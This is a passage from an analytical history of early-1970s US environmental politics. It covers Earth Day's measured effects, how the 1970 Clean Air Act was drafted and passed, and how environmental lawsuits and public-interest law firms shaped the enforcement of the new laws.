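Seven of the twelve targeted incumbents lost, a high share given that most incumbents win, but several might well have lost without the campaign. The campaigners had looked for members in close races whose districts had a major environmental problem and a strong Earth Day organization. Ten of the twelve were Republicans, according to HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017), and the president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm election.

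The campaign spent about $50,000, or roughly $4,200 per race. It may have decided some of these races, but nobody has shown that it decided any particular one. Even a campaign this small could decide a close race. If an incumbent lost by 2,000 votes, a campaign that moved 1,001 voters from him to his opponent would have defeated him. Showing that this happened would require a survey of why people voted as they did, or a comparison with equally vulnerable incumbents whom the campaign had left alone. Hayes says that environmental voters "clearly" exceeded the margin of victory, but offers neither kind of evidence. HuffPost credits hundreds of students who turned out voters in the target districts, but does not show how many extra votes they won.

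The Dirty Dozen campaign could still have frightened the members who survived. Hayes believes this fear explains the overwhelming votes for the Clean Air Act, but both chambers had passed their versions of the bill before the November election. Fallon's primary defeat came earlier, and the November results could have affected the final negotiations between House and Senate, so the campaign may have had some influence, but less than Hayes implies. McCloskey recalls the Clean Air Act as one of the laws that Congress enacted between 1971 and 1974, after the seven had left, but Nixon signed it on 31 December 1970.

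### Rain on Earth Day

Hungerman and Moorthy examined what Earth Day achieved more carefully, by comparing places according to their weather on 22 April 1970. Comparing towns by the size of their events would not have isolated Earth Day's effect, because a town that already cared about the environment would probably have held a larger event and also had cleaner air later. Rain would have kept some people at home, but should have been unrelated to what a community already thought about pollution. If the places where it rained turned out differently years later, Earth Day is a plausible reason.

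For each county, Hungerman and Moorthy took the precipitation on Earth Day and subtracted the average for 22 April over the years 1968 to 1990. They then estimated, in simplified form,

*y* = *α* + *φr* + controls + error

where *y* is an outcome such as air pollution, *r* is the unusual rain, and *φ* is how much the outcome changes with each extra unit of rain. The controls include information about the community from the 1970 census. The rainfall was not significantly related to those characteristics, as one would hope if it fell more or less at random.

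The first step in the argument, that rain reduced turnout, has the weakest evidence. In the 1973 survey, an extra 4 millimeters of rain was associated with a drop of just under one percentage point in the share of people who reported a protest in 1970. Only 48 people reported one, and the result changes with the method of calculation. A much larger survey also linked rain on Earth Day to less environmental volunteering, but it covers only 2002 to 2014. Rain may also have had effects besides lower turnout, such as shorter events or less local news coverage.

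The table gives the main results. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average and lets readers compare effects on quite different things.

| Outcome | Data | Change with one standard deviation more rain |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to environmental spending, among people under 20 in 1970 | General Social Survey, 1977–1993 | 0.08 standard deviations higher |
| Carbon monoxide in the air | County monitors, 1970–1988 | 0.086 standard deviations higher |
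| Share of babies born with a congenital abnormality | National birth records, 1980–1988 | 0.13 standard deviations higher |

Hungerman and Moorthy cite the sociologist Riley Dunlap's observation that few surveys tracked environmental opinion over these years. They knew of only one that was large enough, covered most of the country and recorded where people lived. Respondents said whether the country was spending too little, about the right amount or too much on "improving and protecting the environment". Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, an extra millimeter of rain that day had about the same effect on the answer as being a year older. The effect was strongest for those who had been of school age. Across all ages it was smaller and only marginally significant, perhaps because adults were more likely to follow Earth Day on television, whatever the weather.

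The difference in carbon monoxide was about 0.115 parts per million, or one twenty-fifth of the general decline over the period. It did not become statistically significant until five years after Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that the students whose views had changed needed time to grow up and start driving. They calculate that if young drivers alone were responsible for the difference in 1975, Earth Day must have cut their emissions by about 30 percent. They consider this plausible because the average car's emissions fell by 40 percent between 1970 and 1975. But that fall came largely from better technology, and 30 percent is a large effect to expect from a change of attitude.

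The result for newborns is the most surprising. Ten extra millimeters of rain, a very wet day by the standards of these data, was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in congenital abnormalities, which only about 1 percent of babies had. That is a large effect for a single day's weather to have on children born a decade or more later. Hungerman and Moorthy found no reliable effect on birth weight, and whether their estimate for fetal deaths was reliable depended on how they calculated the margin of error.

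They tested the results in several ways. Rain on other days in April 1970 generally had no effect, and neither did rain on 22 April in other years. Provisional records for babies born between 1969 and 1971 showed no significant link with the rain, so the wet places do not seem to have had more abnormalities to begin with. When they limited the influence of extreme rainfall, the effect on attitudes became stronger. They also repeated the calculations with rainfall from other April days between 1968 and 1990 to see how often chance alone would produce results as large. Most of the findings held up well. The carbon monoxide result was the weakest. It was not significant by their usual method in this test, and was only marginally significant in the comparison with other days. Ozone and other pollutants that can travel hundreds of miles showed no effect, as expected if the cause was local behavior.

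Even if all these results are right, they do not show what moved Congress in 1970. The method compares wet places with dry ones, so it misses any effect Earth Day had on the whole country. Suppose Earth Day raised support for clean air laws by ten percentage points everywhere, and by two more in dry places. The method would detect only the two points. Hungerman and Moorthy acknowledge this, and say that any national benefits, such as federal laws, would be in addition to their estimates. The effects they found also came too late, since the attitude data begin in 1977 and most of the people whose views changed were too young to vote in 1970.

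## The Clean Air Act of 1970: Nixon and Muskie compete

Unlike NEPA, the clean air bill put heavy costs on private firms, but they failed to stop it. Nixon proposed a stronger air law in February 1970. A Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie, Nixon's most likely opponent in the 1972 election, then wrote a bill much stricter than the president wanted.

### Federal air law before 1970

The first federal law on air pollution, passed in 1955, was two pages long. It funded research and offered help to states that wanted it. The Clean Air Act of 1963 gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare limited regulatory powers, which he could use largely at his discretion and only after long conferences with state officials and polluters. Congress extended federal control to emissions from new cars in 1965. The Air Quality Act of 1967 called for regional standards but left the states to set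 and enforce them.

Industry had its own reasons to accept the last two laws. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985) argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* that car makers and coal producers turned to Washington to escape stricter or conflicting state rules. California was already regulating car emissions, and New York and Pennsylvania were considering it. A company facing three sets of state rules might have to build three versions of each car, so one mild federal rule was cheaper. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own limits for new cars. Producers of high-sulfur coal faced a similar threat from cities and states that wanted to restrict sulfur in fuel, so the slow procedures of the 1967 act suited these producers.

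This argument explains why the early laws were weak and why industry tolerated them, but not the law of 1970, because by then the car makers already had their uniform rule. But they had also moved nearly all future fights over car emissions to Washington, and a strict federal limit would now apply almost everywhere at once.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, focuses on the states' interests instead. He argues that older industrial states were already moving to control their own pollution, and that national minimum standards stopped less developed states from undercutting them. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, remembered the governor of Alabama advertising in Indiana newspapers for factories to move south, where they could pour waste into the river. Such competition is a good reason for national standards, but it had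 existed for years before 1970.

### What Muskie and his staff learned

Muskie did not choose to work on pollution. He ended up on the unglamorous Public Works Committee after quarreling with Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, and in 1963 he became the first chairman of its pollution subcommittee. He is supposed to have asked, "What the hell do I care about air coming from Maine?" *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) tells the story, drawing on White House memos, interviews and the surviving stenographic notes of the subcommittee's closed meetings.

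By 1964 Muskie was calling the effort against air pollution a "war", but his bills were cautious. At the 1968 colloquium on environmental policy he warned Congress to avoid "the straitjacket of Federal standards". His air bill before the Senate in December 1969 would still have required regulators to consider whether controls were technically feasible.

The weak results of the 1967 act and the conduct of the car makers changed Muskie's mind about how to write a law. The car makers had assured him that they would comply voluntarily and report on their progress, but Ruckelshaus recalled that Muskie became convinced they had lied to him. In September 1969 the Nixon administration settled a civil suit that accused the companies of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution-control devices. Muskie concluded that if a law asked only for what was feasible, industry would decide what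 that meant.

His two main aides drew a related lesson about government agencies. Leon Billings ran the subcommittee's staff for the Democrats and described himself as a political man who knew nothing about the environment. Thomas Jorling, the Republicans' lawyer, had a postgraduate education in ecology, which was rare at the time. They shared a truck to work and discussed the day's business. Jorling believed that giving an agency discretion "always meant either delay or non-performance", so they went through drafts changing "may" to "shall". They also cut words such as "significantly", which a reluctant official or a company's lawyer could dispute.

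### Nixon's proposal and the House bill

Nixon's interest in pollution grew with Muskie's chances of becoming president. Muskie had become the leading Democrat after a fatal car accident at Chappaquiddick in July 1969 damaged Senator Edward Kennedy politically. Nixon's environmental adviser, John Whitaker, remembered the president telling him he wanted a cleanup that would not hurt the economy, and adding, "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie". Whitaker noted in April 1970 that Nixon wanted a position between Muskie's Senate committee and its more conservative counterpart in the House.

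In *Senator Edmund Muskie's Enduring Legacy in the Courts*, Lazarus (2015) regards Nixon's environmentalism as political posturing that was meant to undercut Muskie and lasted less than two years. Nixon's own words support this view. In April 1971, four months after signing the Clean Air Act, he told car executives in a recorded conversation that his views on the environment were "extremely pro-business". He may have been flattering his guests, but he also told them that his administration was fighting a delaying action.

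Even so, Nixon's proposal changed what the Senate was considering. The Senate had been working on small additions to the existing law, such as rules for jets and noise. On 10 February 1970, Nixon sent Congress a 37-point environmental program that called for national air quality standards. Eight days later, 29 Republican senators and four Democrats introduced a bill to create them. In March, Muskie's side responded with a bill to amend the whole Clean Air Act and admitted that the aims of the 1967 law had been "limited".

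The House quickly passed a bill based largely on Nixon's proposals. Members introduced it on 27 April, five days after Earth Day, and passed it in June with one vote against. Some members proposed an amendment setting a 1975 deadline for clean cars, but they narrowly lost. The bill the House passed therefore understated support for a much tougher law, which almost half of those voting on the amendment already wanted.

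### *Vanishing Air* and the EPA

Muskie's reputation as the Senate's "Mr. Clean" came under attack in May 1970, when a study group working for Ralph Nader published *Vanishing Air*. The book, by John Esposito, blamed Muskie for the failings of the 1967 act. Nader, a consumer advocate known for attacking the car industry over safety, accused Muskie of being in the pocket of Maine's paper companies, according to Manheim (2020) in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*. Billings organized Muskie's counterattack.

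The book probably added to the pressure on Muskie to write a stricter bill, since a presidential candidate could not risk seeming friendly to polluters. Historians often say it shamed him into doing so, but he had introduced his broader bill in March, two months before the book appeared. The feasibility test disappeared from his legislation at some point after December 1969, so Nixon's message and Earth Day could also have prompted that change.

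On 9 July, Nixon sent Congress a plan for the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the law on government reorganization, the plan would take effect without a new statute unless either chamber rejected it, and neither did. The EPA opened in December with staff and programs from fifteen existing federal bodies. As late as 23 July, members of Muskie's subcommittee were still discussing what the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare should do under the air bill. The final act gave the work to the EPA, whose main job was controlling pollution, and Muskie got the administration to promise that the agency would argue for the environment rather than act as a neutral judge.

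### The Senate bill

The subcommittee met behind closed doors through the summer. Muskie looked for consensus and would listen to questions for hours, but he insisted that regulators should set air quality standards to protect health, including the health of children, the old and the sick, without regard to cost. He told his colleagues that what looked too expensive now might seem cheap in ten years.

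Muskie accepted national standards reluctantly because he feared that Congress would set them low enough to satisfy the least willing state, leaving vulnerable people unprotected. John Sherman Cooper, a Republican from Kentucky, teased him that he had rejected everything else Nixon wanted, so he might at least accept this. Muskie came to see that a health-based standard had to be the same everywhere, because a stricter limit in one region would imply that the government cared more about the people living there.

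The strict timetable came mainly from Thomas Eagleton, a Democrat from Missouri. Nixon's bill aimed for the large cuts in car emissions by 1980. Eagleton pushed to move the date up to 1975 and write it into the statute. He did not claim to know that the companies could meet that deadline, but he told the subcommittee that without a date the work would drag on into the 1990s. He conceded that Congress might have to amend the law within a few years.

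Howard Baker, a Republican from Tennessee, was more confident about the technology. When Billings hinted that the idea was impractical, Baker disagreed. He also saw a political advantage in a statutory date, which would protect the official in charge from constant lobbying for exceptions and delays.

The senators did not treat the car makers' claims as a reliable guide to what was possible, and Jorling's recollections help explain why. During one tense meeting he went to the restroom, where an engineer from General Motors told him, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." Jorling also remembered anonymous envelopes of internal documents that contradicted the companies' testimony. He told the General Motors story almost fifty years later, however, and it rests on one engineer's remark, which did not address cost or dates.

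The Senate passed the bill unanimously in September.

### How the law worked

The act combined air quality standards, which restrict how much of a pollutant may be in the outside air, with emission limits, which restrict how much a particular source may release. Branagan explains in *Nondegradation and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* that the primary national air quality standards protect human health, while the secondary standards protect against other harms, such as damage to crops.

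If the EPA sets the health standard for a pollutant at 10 units and a city's air contains 15, the state has to write a plan that removes a third of the pollution. It can choose whether to get the cuts from power plants, factories or traffic. The standard itself places no requirements on individual factories. If the state fails to produce an adequate plan, the EPA must write one for it. Ruckelshaus called his agency the "gorilla in the closet", because state officials could tell companies to deal with the state or face the EPA. According to Manheim, violators risked fines of $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

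The car limits left much less room for choice because they specified the industry, the size of the cut and the model year. If a 1970 car could emit 100 grams of carbon monoxide over a test drive, a 1975 car could emit no more than 10. Carmakers had about four years to learn how to mass-produce such a car, or five with the one-year delay.

This difference matters for explaining how Congress could be so strict. Schoenbrod (1983), in *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes*, describes laws that set goals as a way for Congress to avoid hard decisions, since legislators can promise healthy air and leave others to decide who pays for it. That account fits the air quality standards well but not the car limits, because Congress itself decided that the car makers, who were powerful enough to complain, would have to act.

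### The conference and the signing

The House and Senate now had to agree on one text. The House bill suited the White House, but Nixon's staff felt unable to defend it in public. Whitaker wrote on 17 September that openly opposing Muskie's bill would make them look "too soft on pollution" and would probably change nothing. Another aide, Ken Cole, suggested on 3 October that delaying the bill until after the congressional elections would give them more room to maneuver. He thought it would be no great loss if the delay killed the bill.

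Just before the elections, the House negotiators accepted the 1975 deadline. Billings wrote that when they returned afterwards, nobody could quite remember having done so. This is some of the best evidence that voters mattered, because the negotiators gave way when they were about to face the electorate and changed their minds once re-elected. It isn't conclusive, because the account comes from Billings, who was on the Senate's side, and the White House was also working to strengthen the House negotiators' resistance.

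The negotiations lasted another month. The House finally offered to keep the 1975 date if the government could extend it without limit. Senate staff drew up four compromises that would each have given the car makers a second extra year. Several senators seemed ready to accept one, and the committee's chairman, Jennings Randolph, badly wanted to. Muskie refused. When a staff member warned him that he had killed the bill, he answered, "then let the bill die". The Senate negotiators voted eight to none to back him, and the House gave in. Both chambers approved the result on 18 December.

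Nixon could still have let the bill lapse by not signing it. Russell Train, who now chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, had told him in October that the bill was "extremely tough" but that its basic ideas were Nixon's own. Ruckelshaus praised the bill publicly on 17 December, which made a veto more awkward. Cooper and Randolph went to the White House around Christmas to plead for it. Nixon signed it on 31 December and did not invite Muskie. His staff said he didn't want Muskie to get most of the camera time.

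### Two explanations of the escalation

The political scientist Charles O. Jones saw the air law as an exception to the usual pattern, in which bills get weaker as they move through Congress. According to the publisher's summary, his book *Clean Air* (1975) argues that widespread public demand for unrealistic controls in the late 1960s disrupted the normal process. Legislators responded with "policy beyond capability", meaning requirements that went further than anyone knew how to carry out. *Air pollution and contemporary environmental politics* (1973) calls the process that leads to such policy "speculative augmentation", in which legislators raise the demands of a bill on the guess that industry and government will find a way to meet them.

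Elliott, Ackerman and Millian put more weight on the competition between Nixon and Muskie. They called it a politicians' dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Daniels and colleagues quote them as saying that the act took "a form which was more stringent than either of them would have preferred".

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Nixon and Muskie each choose between backing a moderate bill and a strict one. The strict bill passes if either man backs it. Both privately think it would go too far, so each loses 1 point if it passes. If only one man backs it, he also gains 3 points with voters and his rival loses 3. If they make the same choice, neither gains an advantage with voters. In each cell, the first number is Nixon's total and the second is Muskie's.

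| | Muskie backs moderate bill | Muskie backs strict bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Nixon backs moderate bill** | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| **Nixon backs strict bill** | +2, −4 | −1, −1 |

Nixon does better by being strict whatever Muskie does. He gets 2 instead of 0 if Muskie is moderate, and −1 instead of −4 if Muskie is strict. Muskie faces the same choice, so both back the strict bill and get −1 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had been moderate.

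Nixon and Muskie could have kept to a moderate bill if a respected environmental organization had endorsed it and told its supporters that it was good enough. Suppose this reduced the electoral gain from being stricter from 3 points to half a point. Whoever first broke a moderate agreement would then gain 0.5 points with voters but lose 1 from the stricter law, so neither would have a reason to break it. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian thought that no group could do this in 1970, because the environmental organizations were too new to make a deal and get their supporters to accept it.

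### How much came from the rivalry

The example works only if both men wanted a milder law. Nixon clearly did, but he did not act quite as the table describes. He made a proposal in February and never strengthened it to match Muskie's. After the Senate passed its bill, his staff tried privately to weaken it. The rivalry mattered because it made him put national standards on the agenda and then made open opposition too politically risky. The memos by Whitaker and Cole are strong evidence for this because they wrote them at the time, for colleagues rather than the public.

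Muskie's preferences are harder to establish. His 1968 remark about a straitjacket and his bill of December 1969 suggest that he would have accepted a weaker law before Nixon began competing with him. A year later he risked losing the whole bill rather than give the car makers one more year, even though his colleagues would have let him compromise. He may have come to believe in the deadline, or he may have been thinking of the 1972 presidential election, or both. If he did prefer the strict bill by then, only Nixon faced a dilemma.

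The subcommittee's notes also show that several of the toughest provisions did not come from either rival.

| Provision | Who pushed for it | Connection with the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| National air quality standards | Nixon, over Muskie's early doubts | Strong |
| Health standards without a feasibility test | Muskie | Probable |
| The 1975 deadline for cars | Eagleton, with Baker's support | Indirect |
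| Mandatory wording | Billings and Jorling | Weak |
| More federal power over state plans | Muskie's subcommittee and the House negotiators | Weak |

Baker's role is especially hard to explain by the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie. He was a Republican with no wish to help Muskie defeat Nixon, yet he argued for the bill's toughest demands and made it politically safer for other Republicans to support them. Eagleton was a Democrat, but he wasn't competing with Nixon for the presidency either.

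Accounts differ on how much the staff contributed. Manheim says that, unusually, five senators, three of them Republicans, did most of the drafting themselves. The president of General Motors, Edward Cole, told Billings over dinner that no member of the committee had read the bill and that Billings was the real cause of the industry's trouble. Neither account is neutral, since Manheim relied on interviews with Billings, who liked to say that staff had "damn little influence", and Cole had an interest in portraying the bill as the work of an unelected aide. According to the notes, the senators chose the main policies and the staff made the wording hard to evade.

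But the talents of this group do not fully explain why the law was so strict. Muskie, Baker, Eagleton and Billings were all in the Senate or on its staff in December 1969, when Muskie's bill still had its feasibility test. Nine months later they produced a bill without one. Most of what had changed was outside the committee: Nixon's proposal, Earth Day and Nader's attack. These events came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

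Jones's emphasis on public demand explains why so many people with no stake in the presidential race wanted a tough law. The clearest examples are the House members who nearly won the June vote on the 1975 deadline. A private poll for the White House in May 1971, five months after the signing, found that 77 percent of the public favored closing any factory that continually broke pollution laws. Forty-five percent would shut down polluters even if many of their own neighbors lost their jobs. The poll came too late to influence the bill, and its questions concerned lawbreakers rather than how strict the limits should be, but the results suggest that politicians were right to fear looking soft on pollution.

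Jones's phrase "beyond capability" needs qualifying, because the senators knew they were asking for more than industry said it could do but doubted that industry was telling the truth. The only way to find out was to set a demanding limit, with a one-year extension in case the companies turned out to be right. Eagleton's admission that Congress might have to amend the law makes their decision look more like a calculated gamble than a surrender to public emotion.

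The claim that environmental groups were too new to bargain fits the conference. The dispute had narrowed to whether car makers should get a second extra year. Several senators thought that reasonable, but nobody outside Congress had the standing to tell environmentalists so. Muskie could therefore say that any further extension would gut the bill and that the country ought to know about it, and none of the other seven senators wanted to be the one who had agreed to it.

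## Lawsuits and professional organizations, 1965–1977

Environmental groups may have been too new to bargain over the clean air bill, but some of their lawyers had already begun to influence government through the courts. In 1965 an alliance of conservation groups and three towns persuaded a federal court to cancel the license for a power plant on the Hudson River.

### Storm King

Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, wanted to build the plant at Storm King Mountain. It would have stored energy like a huge battery. When demand for electricity was low, pumps would push river water up to a reservoir more than a thousand feet above, and when demand was high, the water would run back down through generators. The plant would return two kilowatts for every three the pumps used. The company put the cost at $162 million, including about 25 miles of overhead power lines. The Federal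 Power Commission, which licensed such projects, approved it in March 1965.

The opponents, who called themselves the Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference, first had to show that they could sue. The law allowed a challenge from any party "aggrieved" by a license, and the Commission argued that this meant people who had lost money. In *Scenic Hudson Preservation v. Fed. Power*, Judge Hays (1965) held that people who had shown a special interest in scenery, conservation or recreation through their activities also qualified. More conventionally, he added that a hiking organization in the alliance had 17 miles of trails in the area, and that the reservoir would flood part of them.

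This ruling eased the problem of free riding, because a lawsuit needed only one qualified plaintiff and enough money for a lawyer.

Congress had left the decision on whether to approve the plant to the Commission, so Hays ruled only on whether the Commission had studied the question properly, and he found that it had not. Alexander Lurkis, an engineer with 39 years' experience, had offered to testify that gas turbines in the city would do the same job and save customers $132 million. The Commission rejected his offer as too late, although it did not issue the license until two months afterwards. It also turned away fishing groups who said the pumps would destroy striped bass eggs, and it accepted the company's estimate for underground cables despite its own staff's doubts. Hays wrote that the Commission had to look into the alternatives itself rather than behave like "an umpire blandly calling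 balls and strikes."

The victory was provisional. The Commission studied the project again and granted a new license, which the same court, the Second Circuit, upheld in *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1971). Opposition continued, and Consolidated Edison gave up the plant in a settlement in 1980.

The 1965 decision interpreted a law on water power that already mentioned recreation, so it bound only one agency. Four years later NEPA required every federal agency to study alternatives. That duty closely resembles the one in the decision, but the histories of NEPA trace it to Udall, Caldwell and the Senate staff, not to this case. One modest connection is that the House subcommittee that held hearings on the Hudson's fish in May 1965 belonged to the committee that later handled Dingell's bill for NEPA.

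### DDT and the Environmental Defense Fund

In 1966 Victor Yannacone, a lawyer on Long Island, sued the local mosquito commission to stop it from spraying DDT, the pesticide Carson had made notorious. A judge temporarily halted the spraying. The next year Yannacone and several scientists who had helped him founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to bring more such cases, with scientists as expert witnesses. On Earth Day in 1970, Yannacone told an audience at Michigan State University to "sue the bastards!" Roderick Cameron, EDF's director, complained that year that industries could develop their technical knowledge and make their wishes known, while ecological arguments too often went unheard. Lawsuits helped because a court had to listen to both sides.

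The suits against DDT later moved to the federal courts. *Public interest law its past and future* (1976) counts them among the major successes of spring 1970. In *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015), the historian Paul Sabin credits the new legal organizations with helping to push DDT off the American market.

### The Ford Foundation and the founding of NRDC

In November 1968, Gus Speth and other Yale law students drafted a plan for an "Environmental Legal Defense Fund". Their models were the American Civil Liberties Union, Ralph Nader and the legal arm of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. One early contact told Speth that the proposal's details had not made much of an impression, but that "our eyes popped out" at the students' résumés.

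The Ford Foundation, a large private charity, was interested but wanted older people in charge, so it made the students merge with a group of established New York lawyers, some of whom had fought the Storm King plant. Together they formed the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in 1970. Ford became the main funder of NRDC, EDF and several similar public-interest law firms, which are nonprofits that bring cases for a cause instead of for paying clients.

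Ford attached conditions to the money, which Sabin documents from the foundation's archive. Four eminent lawyers advised Ford on these grants and reviewed each firm's board and its internal litigation committee. Ford made the Center for Law and Social Policy, another of the firms, wait more than a year while it recruited more prominent trustees. It also pressed Bruce Terris, a founder of the center who chaired the Democratic Party's committee in Washington, D.C., to give up one of the two positions, and he left the center. Yannacone complained that EDF had forced him out to please Ford, although he and EDF had other disagreements. Notes from a meeting at the foundation describe him as a man who "could not be advised, guided or controlled".

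The Ford Foundation had reason to be nervous. In February 1969 members of Congress had questioned its president, McGeorge Bundy, about grants to politicians' aides. That spring Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House tax-writing committee, sent Bundy two letters about a rumored plan to fund a "novel approach" to environmental law.

### The tax dispute of 1970

NRDC needed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to recognize it as a charity so that donors could deduct their gifts and the Ford Foundation could fund it safely. In 1970 the IRS refused to recognize NRDC's legal work as charitable and threatened the status of every similar foundation-funded law firm. Defending poor people in court was clearly charitable, but IRS staff doubted that environmental lawsuits were, because they might serve the private interests of whoever paid for them. Ford's own advisers were divided, and Lewis Powell, later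 a Supreme Court justice, told the foundation that the firms would not qualify.

The firms and their allies fought back quickly. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, sent Nixon a telegram asking him to have the decision reversed. Russell Train and William Ruckelshaus defended the firms. The dean of a leading law school told the Treasury that his faculty struggled daily to persuade students that they could achieve change without violence, and that these firms were among the best proof. The IRS backed down in November. Sabin found that the White House had pressed the IRS to act against left-wing groups funded by foundations, but found no document that named NRDC as a target.

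The dean's letter suggests that the protests helped the lawyers indirectly, by making a lawsuit look moderate. The dates also support the view that the groups were too new to bargain over the clean air bill. NRDC was fighting for its funding that autumn, while House and Senate negotiators were arguing about the 1975 deadline. Charitable status steered the firms away from Congress, because a charity may do only limited lobbying but may file as many lawsuits as it can afford.

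### What the new laws added

NEPA let these lawyers demand an environmental impact statement from every federal agency. Opponents of a dam, for example, only had to show that the statement was missing or inadequate, not that the dam was a mistake. They brought these cases under the courts' ordinary power to review agency actions.

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act went further by creating the citizen suit, which allows "any person" to sue a polluter for breaking an emission limit, or the head of the EPA for failing to perform a duty that the law does not leave to his discretion. This made the change from "may" to "shall" in Billings and Jorling's drafts more important, since private citizens could now enforce each "shall".

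Section 304 also lets a judge order one side to pay the other's legal costs, which mattered a good deal to small organizations. The lawyers who challenged the Alaska oil pipeline, partly under NEPA, spent more than 4,000 hours on the case, and in 1975 the Supreme Court refused to make the pipeline company pay for that time.

### Calvert Cliffs

A case about a nuclear power plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, settled how much NEPA demanded. Before NEPA, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed nuclear plants, had maintained that the law allowed it to consider only radiation, not other environmental harm such as the effect of a plant's hot water on a bay. An appeals court had agreed.

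NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970, but the AEC did not adopt full rules for applying it until December. Under these rules, the company seeking a license wrote an environmental report, which the AEC's staff used to prepare the detailed statement that NEPA required. The staff then sent the statement to other agencies and made it public. Opponents of the plant accepted these steps but objected to four rules that limited what happened next. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all four in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971).

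| What the AEC's rules said | What the court required |
|---|---|
| The board that held license hearings would ignore environmental issues unless someone raised them | The board must examine the staff's statement in every case |
| Nobody could raise issues other than radiation at hearings announced before 4 March 1971 | The AEC could not wait 14 months to apply the law |
| If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, the AEC would not look further | The AEC must weigh the remaining harm against the plant's benefits |
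| For plants already under construction, the AEC would consider no changes until it was time for the operating license | The AEC must consider changes, and even a halt to construction, while they were still affordable |

The third rule mattered because a plant could meet a state's standard and still do needless damage. Suppose a state lets power plants warm a river by up to 5 degrees. It will certify a new plant that would warm the river by 4 degrees, even if a cheap cooling system would reduce the warming to 1 degree. Under its rule, the AEC would never have asked about the cooling system.

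The AEC argued that NEPA was vague and left it free to decide how to comply. The judges agreed about section 101, which requires only "practicable" measures consistent with other national goals, but not about section 102, which agencies must follow "to the fullest extent possible". The House and Senate negotiators who added that phrase, which looked like a loophole, had explained in writing that no agency should use it to avoid complying, and that it excused an agency only when another law made compliance impossible. The court therefore held that section 102 created "judicially enforceable duties", and that delay, cost and inconvenience did not excuse noncompliance.

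NEPA's procedures were now binding. A court had to send a decision back if the AEC skipped a step, but if the AEC considered the damage to the bay in good faith and approved the plant anyway, the court would probably have to accept the decision unless it was arbitrary.

The opinion is weakest on water pollution. Jackson had told the Senate that, under his compromise with Muskie, an agency would not need to write a detailed statement on water quality once a state had certified a project. The judges acknowledged this but called the record "meager" and preferred their own reading of the text. They enforced a stricter law than Jackson, its sponsor, had described, and Congress undid part of their ruling in the Clean Water Act of 1972.

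Lawyers saw at once that the ruling applied well beyond nuclear power. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) said the ruling meant that all federal agencies would have to change how they made decisions. Judges soon began stopping projects. In Tennessee, three organizations and one individual obtained an order halting a dam project of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, because the agency had filed no impact statement. Judge McCree upheld the order on appeal.

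### Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus

Courts also derived new policy from the Clean Air Act. The act set out how states should clean up air that was dirtier than the national standards, but it had no specific rule for air that was already cleaner. If the standard for a pollutant was 60 units and the air over a desert contained 10, it was unclear whether a state could let the level rise to 59.

Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, believed he had no power to prevent this, and he was due to approve the states' plans on 31 May 1972. The Sierra Club and three other groups sued him under section 304. Their lawyer was Terris, who had left the Center for Law and Social Policy under pressure from Ford. The EPA replied that they should wait until it had approved the plans and then appeal. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Pratt (1972) held that the citizen-suit provision allowed them to sue sooner, and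 on 30 May he barred the EPA from approving any plan that let clean air get significantly worse.

Pratt relied mainly on the act's opening statement of purpose, to "protect and enhance" the nation's air. He reasoned that if Congress wanted to protect the air, it could not have meant to let clean air deteriorate. He also had other evidence, which mattered because a statement of purpose alone is a weak basis for a nationwide rule. In its 1970 report, the Senate committee said that the government should not approve plans that failed to maintain clean air as far as practicable. Administration officials told Congress that year that the bill would not let air quality decline. Thomas Eagleton, who had pressed for the 1975 car deadline, disputed Ruckelshaus's reading at a hearing in 1972. The report for the House bill was less clear, and the act did not define how much deterioration was too much.

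An appeals court affirmed the order, which rested on a judge's interpretation of three words, in November. In 1973 the Supreme Court divided equally, which left the order in force. The EPA then had to write national rules against "significant deterioration", as Judge Wright recounted in a later case about them. The policy affected where companies could build power plants across the country, and in 1977 Congress put a detailed version of it into the Clean Air Act.

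### Which came first

EDF predated all four laws, and the Yale students had their plan more than a year before Nixon signed NEPA. The laws therefore did not create these organizations, although they provided most of their early work.

Little evidence suggests that the organizations helped to pass NEPA or the Clean Air Act. The most likely exception is section 304 of the Clean Air Act, which allows citizen suits. Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, had corresponded with the Ford Foundation in 1968 and drafted a 1970 Michigan law that let citizens sue over environmental damage. Senators Philip Hart and George McGovern proposed a national version. Ideas from lawyers outside Congress could easily have reached the drafters of section 304 this way, but the similarity between the Michigan law and section 304 does not prove that they did.

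The evidence that lawsuits gave the laws their force is much better than the evidence that Earth Day influenced Congress, because both agencies had already decided the opposite of what the courts ordered. Without the Calvert Cliffs case, the AEC would have kept applying its December 1970 rules, and without Pratt's order, the EPA would have approved plans that allowed clean air to get dirtier. No comparable document shows what Congress would have done without Earth Day.

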